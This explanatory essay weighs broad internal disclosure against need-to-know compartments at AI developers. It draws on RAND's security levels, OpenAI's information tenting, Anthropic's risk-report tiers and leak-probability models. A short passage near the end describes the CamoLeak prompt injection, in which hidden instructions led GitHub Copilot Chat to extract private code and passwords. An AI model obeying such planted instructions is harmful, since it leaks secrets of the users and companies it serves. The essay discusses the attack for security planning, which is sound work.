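# Does telling more staff about dangerous findings reduce or increase leaks at AI developers?

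## What counts as a dangerous finding, broad disclosure and a leak

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test them for dangerous abilities before release. When a test finds one, such as the ability to break into well-defended computers, a small team knows about it, and somebody has to decide whether to tell only the few colleagues who need the result for their work, the safety staff, or the whole company. Many security specialists think each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. Others think that staff whom a company trusts with bad news have less reason to leak it.

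A *dangerous finding* is a result learned inside a developer that could help someone cause serious harm, or that shows the developer's own models or security to be unsafe. Examples include a model's ability to help build a weapon, a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a hole in the company's own defences. An *algorithmic insight*, meaning a technique or piece of know-how that materially improves AI systems, also counts if it makes a harmful ability easier to achieve, though most are valuable without being dangerous. People can often pass these insights on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

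A developer that practises *broad internal disclosure* tells all or most of its staff about a finding, including people whose work does not require it. Under the opposite rule, *need-to-know*, people get information only if their task requires it. Companies enforce that rule with *compartments*, which are defined bodies of information, each with its own list of people allowed to see it. An *insider* is anyone with legitimate access to the organisation's information or systems. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since it covers every employee and most employees never leak anything.

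### Three layers of a finding

A developer has to decide how much to reveal about a finding as well as whom to tell. It can separately disclose that the finding exists, what it implies for safety, and how to reproduce it.

One example of a capability finding comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. At the existence layer, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An earlier Anthropic model had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times. The implication was that attackers would no longer need much skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the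 evening and had a complete one by morning, and the company limited the first release to selected industry partners and open-source developers. At the reproduction layer, Anthropic published most of its method, which was to give the model an isolated computer environment and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. That method is little use without the model, so the model was the part of the finding that most needed guarding. It is a file, and a company can restrict access to it while staff discuss the rest of the finding.

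An exploit is different because the danger lies entirely in the instructions. Anthropic (2026) uses a public dashboard to disclose, in stages, the flaws its models have found in other people's software. Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers about a flaw, the dashboard shows only a date and a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but anyone can check later that Anthropic has not altered the record. Once the maintainers have the report, Anthropic adds the severity. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, so instructions for exploiting most of them would still work.

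The example of a security breach also involves Mythos. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model in April 2026. The first layer is that outsiders got in. The second is that limited release had not restricted the model to the users Anthropic chose. The third is how the group got in, which is dangerous to reveal until the gap is closed and nearly harmless afterwards.

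A developer may have commercial motives for restricting the middle layer, which is the one its staff most need to judge the danger. OpenAI, for example, has committed itself to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its top risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. An employee who learns that a model has reached that level therefore learns that, under the company's own policy, work on it should stop. Journalists and investors would very much want to know this, though it would be of no use to a criminal.

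In *tiered disclosure*, the developer tells many people that a finding exists and what it implies, but restricts the details needed to reproduce it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the company's full risk reports, and all staff with regular clearance receive versions with minimal redactions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a smaller, hypothetical case in which a researcher who prepares training data wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. The other team's leader gives her a summary of that dependence but withholds the recipe, because she can do her job without it.

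The layers are not always so easy to separate. Some algorithmic insights take up tens of thousands of lines of code, so a colleague can hear about one without being able to copy it, but others fit in a few sentences, and any useful description reveals them. Software flaws are becoming more like these short insights. When a model can find a flaw after a one-paragraph request, the project's name and the type of flaw already give an attacker much of what they need, which is presumably why Anthropic reveals them last.

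### How findings get out

A *leak* is any unauthorised transfer of inside information to outsiders, whether deliberate, careless or through theft. An employee who is authorised to read a document still leaks it by handing it to a rival, because only the reading was authorised. The six routes below can overlap because four are destinations and two are methods. For example, a hacker may well work for a foreign state.

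| Route | Typical case | Does the risk grow with the number of staff who know? |
|---|---|---|
| Press | An employee describes a finding to a reporter | Yes |
| Outside safety groups | An employee shares results with researchers elsewhere | Yes |
| Competitors | A departing employee carries a technique to a new job | Yes, if the finding fits in someone's head |
| Foreign states | An intelligence service recruits an employee, or breaks in | Recruitment yes, break-ins much less |
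| Accident | Loose talk, or a badly configured website | Talk yes, configuration hardly |
| Hacking | An intruder takes over an account or a device | Indirectly, through the number of copies |

Three OpenAI safety researchers allegedly passed confidential material to an AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI says they violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026).

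People who leak information to competitors may not know they have done so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees often fail to recognise which parts of their knowledge are proprietary. Some current employees also share information across companies. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck mentions getting "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another.

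There is less public evidence about foreign states. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI developers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that a country trying to catch up with the leaders would have to steal models before their release, because stealing them afterwards would leave it months behind. Both arguments are based on interest and opportunity, and they concern two different problems. Telling more staff about a finding gives a spy service more people to bribe or blackmail for it, but makes little difference to a service trying to steal the model file.

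Accidental leaks also differ in whether they depend on how many employees know. The experts RAND's researchers consulted worried most about human contact, including employees who give something away at a conference or a party, sometimes to a person who deliberately steered the conversation toward it. Every additional person who knows can make that mistake. By contrast, when Anthropic exposed internal documents about Mythos through a misconfigured website, the number of employees who had read them made no difference.

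The risk of a finding being stolen by hackers depends more on the copies of it than on how many people know it. In the RAND researchers' worst scenario, a colleague pastes a training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and an intruder then needs only one of their accounts. Broad disclosure by shared document multiplies such targets, whereas word of mouth adds few but still gives more people something to let slip.

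### Where leaking meets whistleblowing

*Whistleblowing* is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside the organisation or outside. Lawful whistleblowing differs from a leak because the employer or the law permits it. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that contains its risk levels, refers employees to an internal procedure for raising concerns. Using these channels is not a leak, and neither is taking evidence to a regulator under a statute that protects the report, even if the employer objects.

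Whistleblowing is also a leak when a person reports a real danger to a recipient whom neither the employer nor the law has approved. The OpenAI dismissals are a borderline case, because the accused were safety researchers and the alleged recipient was a safety organisation. Whether the case involved both whistleblowing and a leak depends on what the three passed on, if anything, and on whether they meant it as a warning or as ordinary talk between people in the same field.

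A warning seldom needs to include the reproduction layer, meaning the details needed to reproduce the finding. A regulator can act on a report that a model writes working exploits without having one, although a sceptical regulator may ask for proof. This is one reason to record which layer a leaker disclosed. A count that treats a warning to the authorities and a stolen exploit as one leak each is almost useless for measuring harm.

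### The case for each policy

Need-to-know rules limit both the number of people who could leak and the damage any one of them can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the risk of theft or leakage rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. They also recommend compartments, so that an intruder or a disloyal employee gets only part of the company's knowledge. This second argument is stronger because it holds even if no trusted employee ever leaks on purpose. An intruder with a stolen password would still get less from a company with compartments than from one without them.

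The best argument for broad disclosure is that it takes away much of the reason to leak. People go to reporters or outside groups when they suspect that management is hiding or ignoring something, and they have less cause for suspicion when the company tells them the truth and lets them argue about it. Wider knowledge also lets more people catch mistakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* observed that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and nobody acts on them. Anthropic gives a related reason for circulating its full risk reports, which is that employees who have read them can object if the public version leaves out something important.

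Some leaders plainly value trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture, according to Fortune (2026), which put the staff at 2,500. This shows that he considers culture important, but it isn't evidence about leaks.

The disagreement is about which of two effects is larger. Need-to-know reduces the number of informed people, while broad disclosure is supposed to reduce the *per-person leak rate*, the chance that one informed person leaks a given secret in a year. If a developer tells a hundred times as many people, the rate must fall to roughly a hundredth of its previous level to keep leaks from increasing. Goodwill can prevent only deliberate leaks, so it doesn't help with a stolen laptop. Disclosure may reduce careless talk a little, since people guard a secret better when they know it is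 one, but for that they need to hear only that the subject is sensitive.

Telling more staff also helps catch errors, which could justify it even if leaks rose. The two camps partly agree. The RAND researchers, who want compartments, also list whistleblower protection as a security measure at the second of their five levels.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Developers don't publish leak rates. To calculate one, an outsider would need to know how many people held each secret, for how long, and how many of them passed it on. The little public evidence about that last number comes mostly from dismissals, and even those can reveal almost nothing about the leak. When OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what information the two had leaked.

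Successful leaks tend to leave no trace. Buck writes that contacts from the AI safety world usually share only what their employers would approve of, but that other researchers at the leading companies occasionally volunteer what seem to be important proprietary secrets. Presumably no employer logged any of those conversations as an incident. A company can mark each recipient's copy of a document and trace the copy if it surfaces, but it can't do this with a spoken remark.

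Detection also varies with the disclosure policy being studied, which is worse than simple undercounting because it skews comparisons between policies. Companies with compartments normally also log and monitor access. In the RAND researchers' scenarios, the company without compartments cannot tell afterwards who read the recipe or how many copies exist, while the company with formal compartments logs each transfer and raises an alert when one is unusual. The company with compartments could therefore easily record more leaks even if it had fewer.

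The ratings cannot show how often employees leak, because they come from 20 experts who judged how feasible various attacks were. They are still useful for planning a defence.

Leaks at open and closed companies are also hard to compare because the companies differ in more than their openness. Pike's *The Rise of Transparency* names Netflix, Stripe and Shopify as companies that try to stay open as they grow, and Apple, Palantir and Oracle as companies that have moved towards need-to-know. Pike also says that a company's market shapes its culture, and that companies tend to restrict information as they get bigger. A company that relies on surprise product launches has more secrets worth leaking and more reporters asking about them. It may also have tightened its rules because of an earlier leak, in which case strict rules and frequent leaks would appear together even if the rules reduced leaks.

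## How AI developers restrict and share dangerous findings today

AI developers publish little about which employees know what. The most detailed public plan for restricting such knowledge comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. It sets out what a company would need to do to keep a secret, which may be more than any company does. Press reports partly describe how OpenAI has restricted information internally, and Anthropic has published rules on which employees may read its risk assessments.

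### RAND's five security levels

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A company can keep weights on a guarded server, but an algorithmic insight also exists in documents, chat messages and people's heads, so the researchers paid much more attention to who learns an insight in the first place. They asked what it would take to keep a given insight from a given attacker, and took no position on which insights a company ought to protect.

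Most of the researchers' evidence came from experts. In May 2025 they ran a two-day workshop in San Francisco with 20 specialists, ten in person and ten contributing remotely in their own time. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants rated how feasible each attack method would be for attackers of different strengths, and how well various security measures would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

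They listed 44 methods of attack, 38 from the earlier work on weights and six that they added. Five of the six involve watching people or getting them to talk. The experts thought that even an amateur could take advantage of a former employee, an exposed password or a badly configured system.

The researchers then described five levels of security. Each level should stop a stronger attacker than the one before, and each includes all the measures from the levels below it.

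| Level | Attacker it should stop | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None |
| 2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it, as a matter of custom |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, lists of authorised people, separate confidentiality agreements and automatic monitoring |
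| 4 | A leading state's routine operation, with 100 specialists and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and no access to the most sensitive insights for anyone acting alone |
| 5 | A top state's priority operation, with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, suppliers and staff for the most sensitive compartments |

The researchers don't include insiders among the attackers until level 3, so they don't expect a company at level 2 to stop an employee who is determined to leak, even though it no longer shares its technical secrets broadly. At level 2, need-to-know access mainly limits what an opportunistic intruder can find.

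Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the whistleblower protection at level 2 as a way for staff to report security concerns, "including insider abuses", without fear of reprisal. This clearly covers an employee who reports a colleague for mishandling secrets, but it is less clear whether it covers one who thinks management is hiding a dangerous test result, the case that matters most to supporters of broad disclosure. The researchers group the measure with other defences against insiders, such as security training and exit procedures, but don't explain how it would make anyone less likely to leak.

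### One request, from no compartments to level 3

The researchers show how the levels differ by following the request about another team's training recipe through each one. Dr. Chen makes the request because her team at FrontierOrg, an imaginary company, is deciding what training data to prioritise. The recipe produces a model of a given ability with far less computing power than competitors need.

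Researchers imagine an AI developer that doesn't compartmentalize information. An employee there downloads an entire recipe to her laptop after a colleague pastes it into a shared chat channel. In this scenario, the recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing.

At level 1, the company has encrypted and logged its chat system and protected its accounts with more than a password. This makes it harder for outsiders to get in, but any employee with a login can still read everything. Dr. Chen, for example, can open the other team's repository and read the full recipe. An intruder who steals any one employee's login can do the same.

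At level 2, an employee can't open the repository. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. No software enforces this, so it depends on managers who know what is sensitive and are willing to say no.

At level 3, the two teams' compartments have the codewords ALPINE and SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE authorises a transfer, and a researcher with access to ALPINE writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques. The summary goes to Dr. Chen through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who tried to collect material from one compartment after another would leave a trail of such requests.

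Dr. Chen learns much the same thing at level 2 as at level 3. The number of people who can read the recipe falls most at level 2, when access shrinks from the whole company to one team and the few others who need it. Level 3 adds enforcement and a record of who received what. If leaks depend mostly on how many people know a secret, a company could get much of the benefit from level 2, a fairly easy change of custom. Level 3's enforcement and records take more effort and matter more against people who would ignore the custom.

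The example covers intruders and recruited spies, but not employees who go to a reporter because the company has hidden something from its staff. Dr. Chen also needs the information for her job, while broad disclosure means telling people who don't. The example therefore can't show whether telling them would make them more loyal or only increase the number of people who could leak.

### What the experts agreed on

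The experts strongly agreed that protecting algorithmic insights requires compartments, and they largely agreed on the basic measures at levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about how burdensome the higher levels would be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how a company works at levels 4 and 5, where staff may face limits on travel and remote work and might have to live on site. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and strict compartments make that difficult.

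The experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that security would be costly, but they differed over whether the protection was worth the cost for a particular company. Most experts with a background in intelligence thought physical measures, such as shielded rooms, were essential against foreign states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money.

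The make-up of the group probably influenced these results. Four participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and three in attacks through human contact. Only one specialised in AI research and one in AI safety. Such a group was unlikely to reject compartments, and the people who would have to work inside them had little say on the drawbacks.

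All of this is expert judgement, and none of it is based on measured leak rates. It gives good reasons to think that compartments limit what a thief can take, but it doesn't show how they affect whether employees want to leak.

It is also unclear how closely today's developers follow the advice, or how many still let their staff read almost everything. The researchers label the level 1 scene, in which any employee can read the recipe, "current best practice". They suggest that most leading developers may already have many of the lower-level measures, but they also call need-to-know sharing a meaningful departure from the open culture at many organisations.

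### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI used something close to level 3 while developing o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through problems step by step before answering. Under a system called *information tenting*, only employees whom the company had "read into" a project could see its material. The tents separated code and data and restricted conversations between teams. These details come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times story based on several unnamed people close to the company. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on the same story, reports that o1 had the codename Strawberry and that only people cleared for it could discuss it in shared office space.

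File permissions can protect a long program, but they can't stop someone from repeating a short insight over lunch. Restricting what staff discuss in the office is one of the few measures that addresses this risk, and colleagues notice it every day.

Some of them found it too strict. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. In RAND's example, Dr. Chen gets a summary because somebody inside the compartment can write one for her. If OpenAI's tents had no such arrangement, a person in her position would have had to work without the answer or join the whole project. All-or-nothing compartments could even increase the number of people who know a whole secret, because the company has to reveal all of it to anyone who needs a part.

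OpenAI later relaxed the system. The same person said that more people were "being read in on the things they need to be" without learning about other matters. OpenAI seems to have divided information into smaller compartments and let more people into each, without returning to telling everyone.

There is no good evidence on whether the tents reduced leaks. Buck and Anders estimate in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, because an early version existed by then. But McKay says OpenAI began tightening security in the summer of 2024, so if the tents were introduced then, they could have helped only near the end of that period. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the underlying technique, which would mean the secret lasted even though some of the people keeping it thought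 their rivals knew it.

OpenAI designed the tents mainly to protect valuable technology from competitors, not to restrict dangerous findings. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation needs only the answers that a model gives its users, so letting fewer employees know how the model works would not have prevented it.

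Even with compartments, employees of the leading companies seem to know a lot. Buck and Anders guess that working in a technical role closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive. They think the most important part of this extra knowledge concerns safety, including how companies train their models to behave and what goes wrong when they try. This is an outsider's estimate, although Buck frequently talks to company staff.

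The advantage is smaller for news about what models can do, because companies now tend to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally. When a company publishes that quickly, hiding the main result from staff keeps it secret for only a few weeks, though the methods behind it can stay valuable for much longer.

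### What Anthropic promises to tell its staff

Anthropic also restricts technical methods. In October 2024, it published a non-binding security plan with several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, covering information such as training techniques. Anthropic intended these compartments to limit the damage from any one attack and reduce the risk from insiders. The plan also included a programme to encourage employees to report risks.

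Anthropic promises to share more about risk itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, requires it to write a Risk Report every three to six months. For each model covered, the report must give the results of tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and describe Anthropic's safeguards and how well they work. It must also estimate the remaining risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Employees therefore learn the first two layers of a dangerous finding, its existence and its implications, whether or not their work requires it.

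Different readers get different versions:

| Reader | Version | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | Final report | No redactions |
| All staff with regular clearance | Final report | "Minimal" redactions |
| Board and the trust that oversees the company | Approved report, with internal feedback | None stated |
| Outside reviewers, when there is a review | Private version | Only redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require, though each reviewer may see only some sections |
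| The public | Published version | More redactions, each one disclosed |

Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy entitled every employee with regular clearance to the unredacted report. Anthropic changed this in version 3.4, which was still current when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December. It explained that some information might be important to the risk assessment but "highly sensitive to the point of meriting greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grew. It did not mention a leak. The change fits Pike's observation that companies tend to restrict information as they get bigger.

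In that explanation, Anthropic admits that most of its staff may sometimes lack information that matters for judging the risk. Fortune put the company's staff at 2,500 in 2026, so the guaranteed minimum of 200 full readers is about 8 per cent, although Anthropic may include more. The policy gives no rule for choosing the 200. A group drawn from many teams would be a much better check on management than 200 people management already trusted to keep quiet.

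The permitted reasons for redaction are also broad. They include legal duties, personal privacy, trade secrets and information that could be used to cause harm, and Anthropic says the list is not complete. The risk of harm would normally justify removing the details needed to reproduce a finding, such as a working exploit. Redacting trade secrets is more awkward, because a description of how the company trained a model can be commercially valuable and also help a reader decide whether the model is safe. Anthropic promises to acknowledge every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason, but it makes no such promise about the version for regular staff.

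Timing also limits the promise, because employees are entitled to the final report, which may appear months after a test. Anthropic asks for internal comments on drafts, but the policy does not specify who gives them. A faster rule requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model it is using internally could pose a significantly greater risk of sabotage, or of dramatically speeding up AI research, than any model it has already analysed publicly. Neither rule entitles all staff to hear about a dangerous result in the week someone discovers it.

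Plans are easier to share than findings. All full-time employees receive the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security and other safeguards, and the public gets a redacted version. Employees can therefore check whether the company is keeping up with its safety plans without learning secrets that would help an attacker.

Anthropic has become more cautious about its own insiders. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that weapons-related misuse was more likely to come from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that once models can automate AI research, developers make sure even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, gains little ability to cause a catastrophe.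 It expects this to require strong compartments, controls or monitoring.

### Outsiders who see more than employees

Anthropic's arrangement is a form of tiered disclosure. Its weakness is that people in the outer tiers have to trust that the missing parts don't change the conclusion, and redactions won't reassure employees who are already suspicious of management.

Anthropic lets outside reviewers see almost everything. Its policy is not to withhold material from them "merely because it is sensitive or to reduce the risk of a leak", so a reviewer may read passages that the company keeps from most of its own employees. The reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust that oversees the company must approve them.

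Anthropic asks the outside reviewers who read its redacted passages to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers can't reveal confidential material, but they can say whether the redactions seem reasonable and whether the hidden passages affect any disagreement they have with the company. This gives employees and the public an independent opinion about information they can't read. It also removes one motive for leaking, because a worried employee no longer has to expose a hidden passage to get someone outside the company to consider it.

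The reviewers also add to the number of people who could leak. Since the July changes, Anthropic has made clear that it may divide a report among several reviewers, so that each sees only the sections in their field. This limits what any one reviewer could leak, but it also makes it harder for them to notice a problem that involves several sections.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The overseeing trust can also request a review at any time. Otherwise, the company says it is working towards outside review.

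Tiers can hide the identity of a model as well as its details. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, names Claude Mythos 5 as one of the main models it assesses but calls another "Model 2". Readers can follow the discussion of Model 2's risks without knowing which model it is. A company could use the same method internally, for example by telling all staff that an unnamed model had failed a safety test. This would warn them without identifying a project they could gossip about, although in a small company many would probably guess.

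### AI assistants that cross compartments

All these arrangements depend on a company controlling who receives what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the company's own AI tools can undermine that control. For example, a coding assistant might be able to search all of FrontierOrg's programs, while each programmer may open only some of them. If somebody on Dr. Chen's team began to write a training script, the assistant could complete it with code from ALPINE. The programmer would have broken no rule and might not realise that the code is secret.

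This increases the number of people who know the recipe without anybody having decided to tell them, though it is not yet a leak because the information has stayed inside the company. The official list of authorised people then omits some of the people who know it. If the recipe later reached a competitor, investigators would start with the wrong suspects.

Security staff at leading AI companies regard this as a growing concern, according to the RAND researchers, but the published evidence is about a slightly different problem. In 2025, a security researcher showed that an attacker could use GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used programming assistant, to extract code and passwords from other people's private projects. The attack, called CamoLeak, used prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant reads. It showed that an assistant with access to secrets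 can pass them to the wrong person, but not how often assistants do so by accident between teams at the same company.

The RAND levels deal with only part of this. At level 2, a company reviews any plan to train a model on sensitive insights and uses the resulting model only within the same security boundary. At level 4, it bans coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers. The ban would keep code from those suppliers, but it would not affect an assistant that runs inside the company and can access too much of the code.

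If an assistant looks things up, the company can let it search only the files that its current user may open. This doesn't work if the company has trained the assistant on restricted code, because the model then contains that knowledge and everyone who uses it has access. The company would have to keep such code out of the training data or maintain separate assistants for separate compartments, which would be expensive and make each assistant less useful.

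Tools for catching leakers have the same problem. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Such a system might well detect an employee gathering secrets from several teams, but it would need access to all of those teams' records, which is more than the company would give almost any person. Anyone who could query the system freely could use it to get around the compartments it was meant to protect.

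## Mathematical models of how leaks grow with the number of people told

The argument for need-to-know starts from a calculation that assumes each informed person has the same chance, p, of leaking a secret in a given year, independently of the others. One person keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p, so N people all keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

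Suppose fifty people know about a finding and p is 1 per cent, an invented figure. The chance that all fifty keep quiet is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of a leak is about 40 per cent. If a thousand people know and p stays the same, a leak is nearly certain, since all of them would keep quiet in only about one year in 23,000.

| People told | Yearly leak rate per person | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
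|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 40% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |

When each person's chance of leaking in a year, p, is small, the chance of at least one leak depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, where N is the number of people told. This product is the expected number of leaks in a year, and two policies are about equally safe when it is the same for both. If p is about 1 per cent at a company that tells fifty people, a company that tells a thousand needs p to be about 0.05 per cent, a twentieth as high, to be as safe.

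Supporters of broad disclosure can reply that restriction raises p by causing resentment. If resentment doubles the rate among the fifty, their risk rises to about 64 per cent, a serious increase but still far below the risk from a thousand people at 1 per cent. To be as risky as the thousand, each of the fifty would need about an 18 per cent chance of leaking every year. Resentment does make it easier for broad disclosure to match the fifty's risk, since the thousand would need a rate of about 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent.

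The risk of a leak grows with time in the same way as it grows with the number of people told. Fifty people who must keep a secret for five years have a 92 per cent chance of leaking it, the same as 250 people who must keep it for one. By the same reasoning, telling 600 people a month before publication is about as risky as telling fifty people a year before. A company that publishes test results within weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos, can therefore tell many more of its staff at the same risk than one that means to keep a training method secret for years.

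### An estimate from exposed conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real cases. He wanted to show that people could not have kept a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer secret for long. In his model, the chance that a secret has come out after t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The model treats exposure as a Poisson process, the standard model of rare, independent events with a steady average rate.

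Grimes's formula uses φ as the expected number of leaks per year, but φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. The model therefore gives at most a 63 per cent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret. For fifty people, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, it gives 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent from the basic calculation. The two results are almost the same when leaks are rare, as they were in the cases Grimes used.

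He took three scandals that insiders had exposed and solved for p by assuming that each one's chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out.

| Case | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
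| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest of these rates, Grimes calculated that at most 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure.

Grimes's published model mistakenly applied a formula for a group of constant size to groups that shrank as members died or left. As a result, some of his curves for the chance that a secret had already come out went down over time, which is impossible. nmrqip (2016) noticed this in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. Grimes (2016) replaced the formula in *Correction* with one that adds up the risk as the group changes. His main results stayed the same because they assumed a constant group.

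The estimates of p have bigger problems. In the discussion that followed nmrqip's comment, Martin Robbins and Richard Tol objected that three cases were too few to support a general figure. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. Using the lowest is cautious when debunking conspiracy theories, because it makes secrets look as easy to keep as possible, but a security officer would want to err towards overestimating the risk of leaks. If a thousand employees knew a secret, the lowest rate would imply a 0.4 per cent chance of a leak each year and the highest about 22 per cent.

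*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) adds that all three secrets came out, while nobody can count the ones that never did. That could make the estimates too high. Grimes's counts of people lower the estimates, because he used the staff of whole organisations. He knew that far fewer than 30,000 people were likely to know about PRISM, and used the larger number on purpose to get a minimum for p. Counting only the 28 FBI analysts who specialised in hair evidence, instead of 500 forensic staff, would have made his estimate for that case 18 times higher, at about 0.44 per cent.

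A leak is also different from an exposure. Hagen points out that in 2006 the technician Mark Klein described his employer AT&T's cooperation with the NSA, and that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Little happened until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, produced proof in 2013. Grimes assumed that one leak was enough to expose a conspiracy, so he measured how long the public took to accept the story. For a dangerous finding, the worst outcome might be a single quiet leak to a capable attacker, which his method would miss.

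All of his cases also involve wrongdoing. We may learn something from them about leaks at a company that hides a failed safety test, but much less about leaks of an algorithmic insight that staff see nothing wrong with keeping secret.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some people leak because they believe it will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Because any of the scientists could act alone, the outcome depended on the one with the most favourable view of publication.

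In their model, each person estimates the value of disclosure, with some random error, and discloses if the estimate is above zero. When disclosure would do harm, p is the chance that one person's error is large enough to make it look beneficial, and the chance that somebody discloses is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then wrongly discloses about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody discloses rises to about a half with four people and over 99.9 per cent with fifty.

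A company can't solve this problem by hiring only well-meaning people, because everyone in the model is already well-meaning. But the bell curve may also provide the best mathematical argument for telling more staff. If willingness to leak follows such a curve, lowering everyone's willingness by about one standard deviation cuts the share who would leak from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. With that twentyfold fall, a company could tell a thousand people instead of fifty at about the same risk of a leak. A frank explanation of why the finding is dangerous and what the company is doing about it might conceivably change opinions that much.

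It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this, since it assumes that the explanation persuades the most determined people as much as everyone else. They may be the hardest to persuade. For example, an employee who sells secrets isn't weighing the public good at all.

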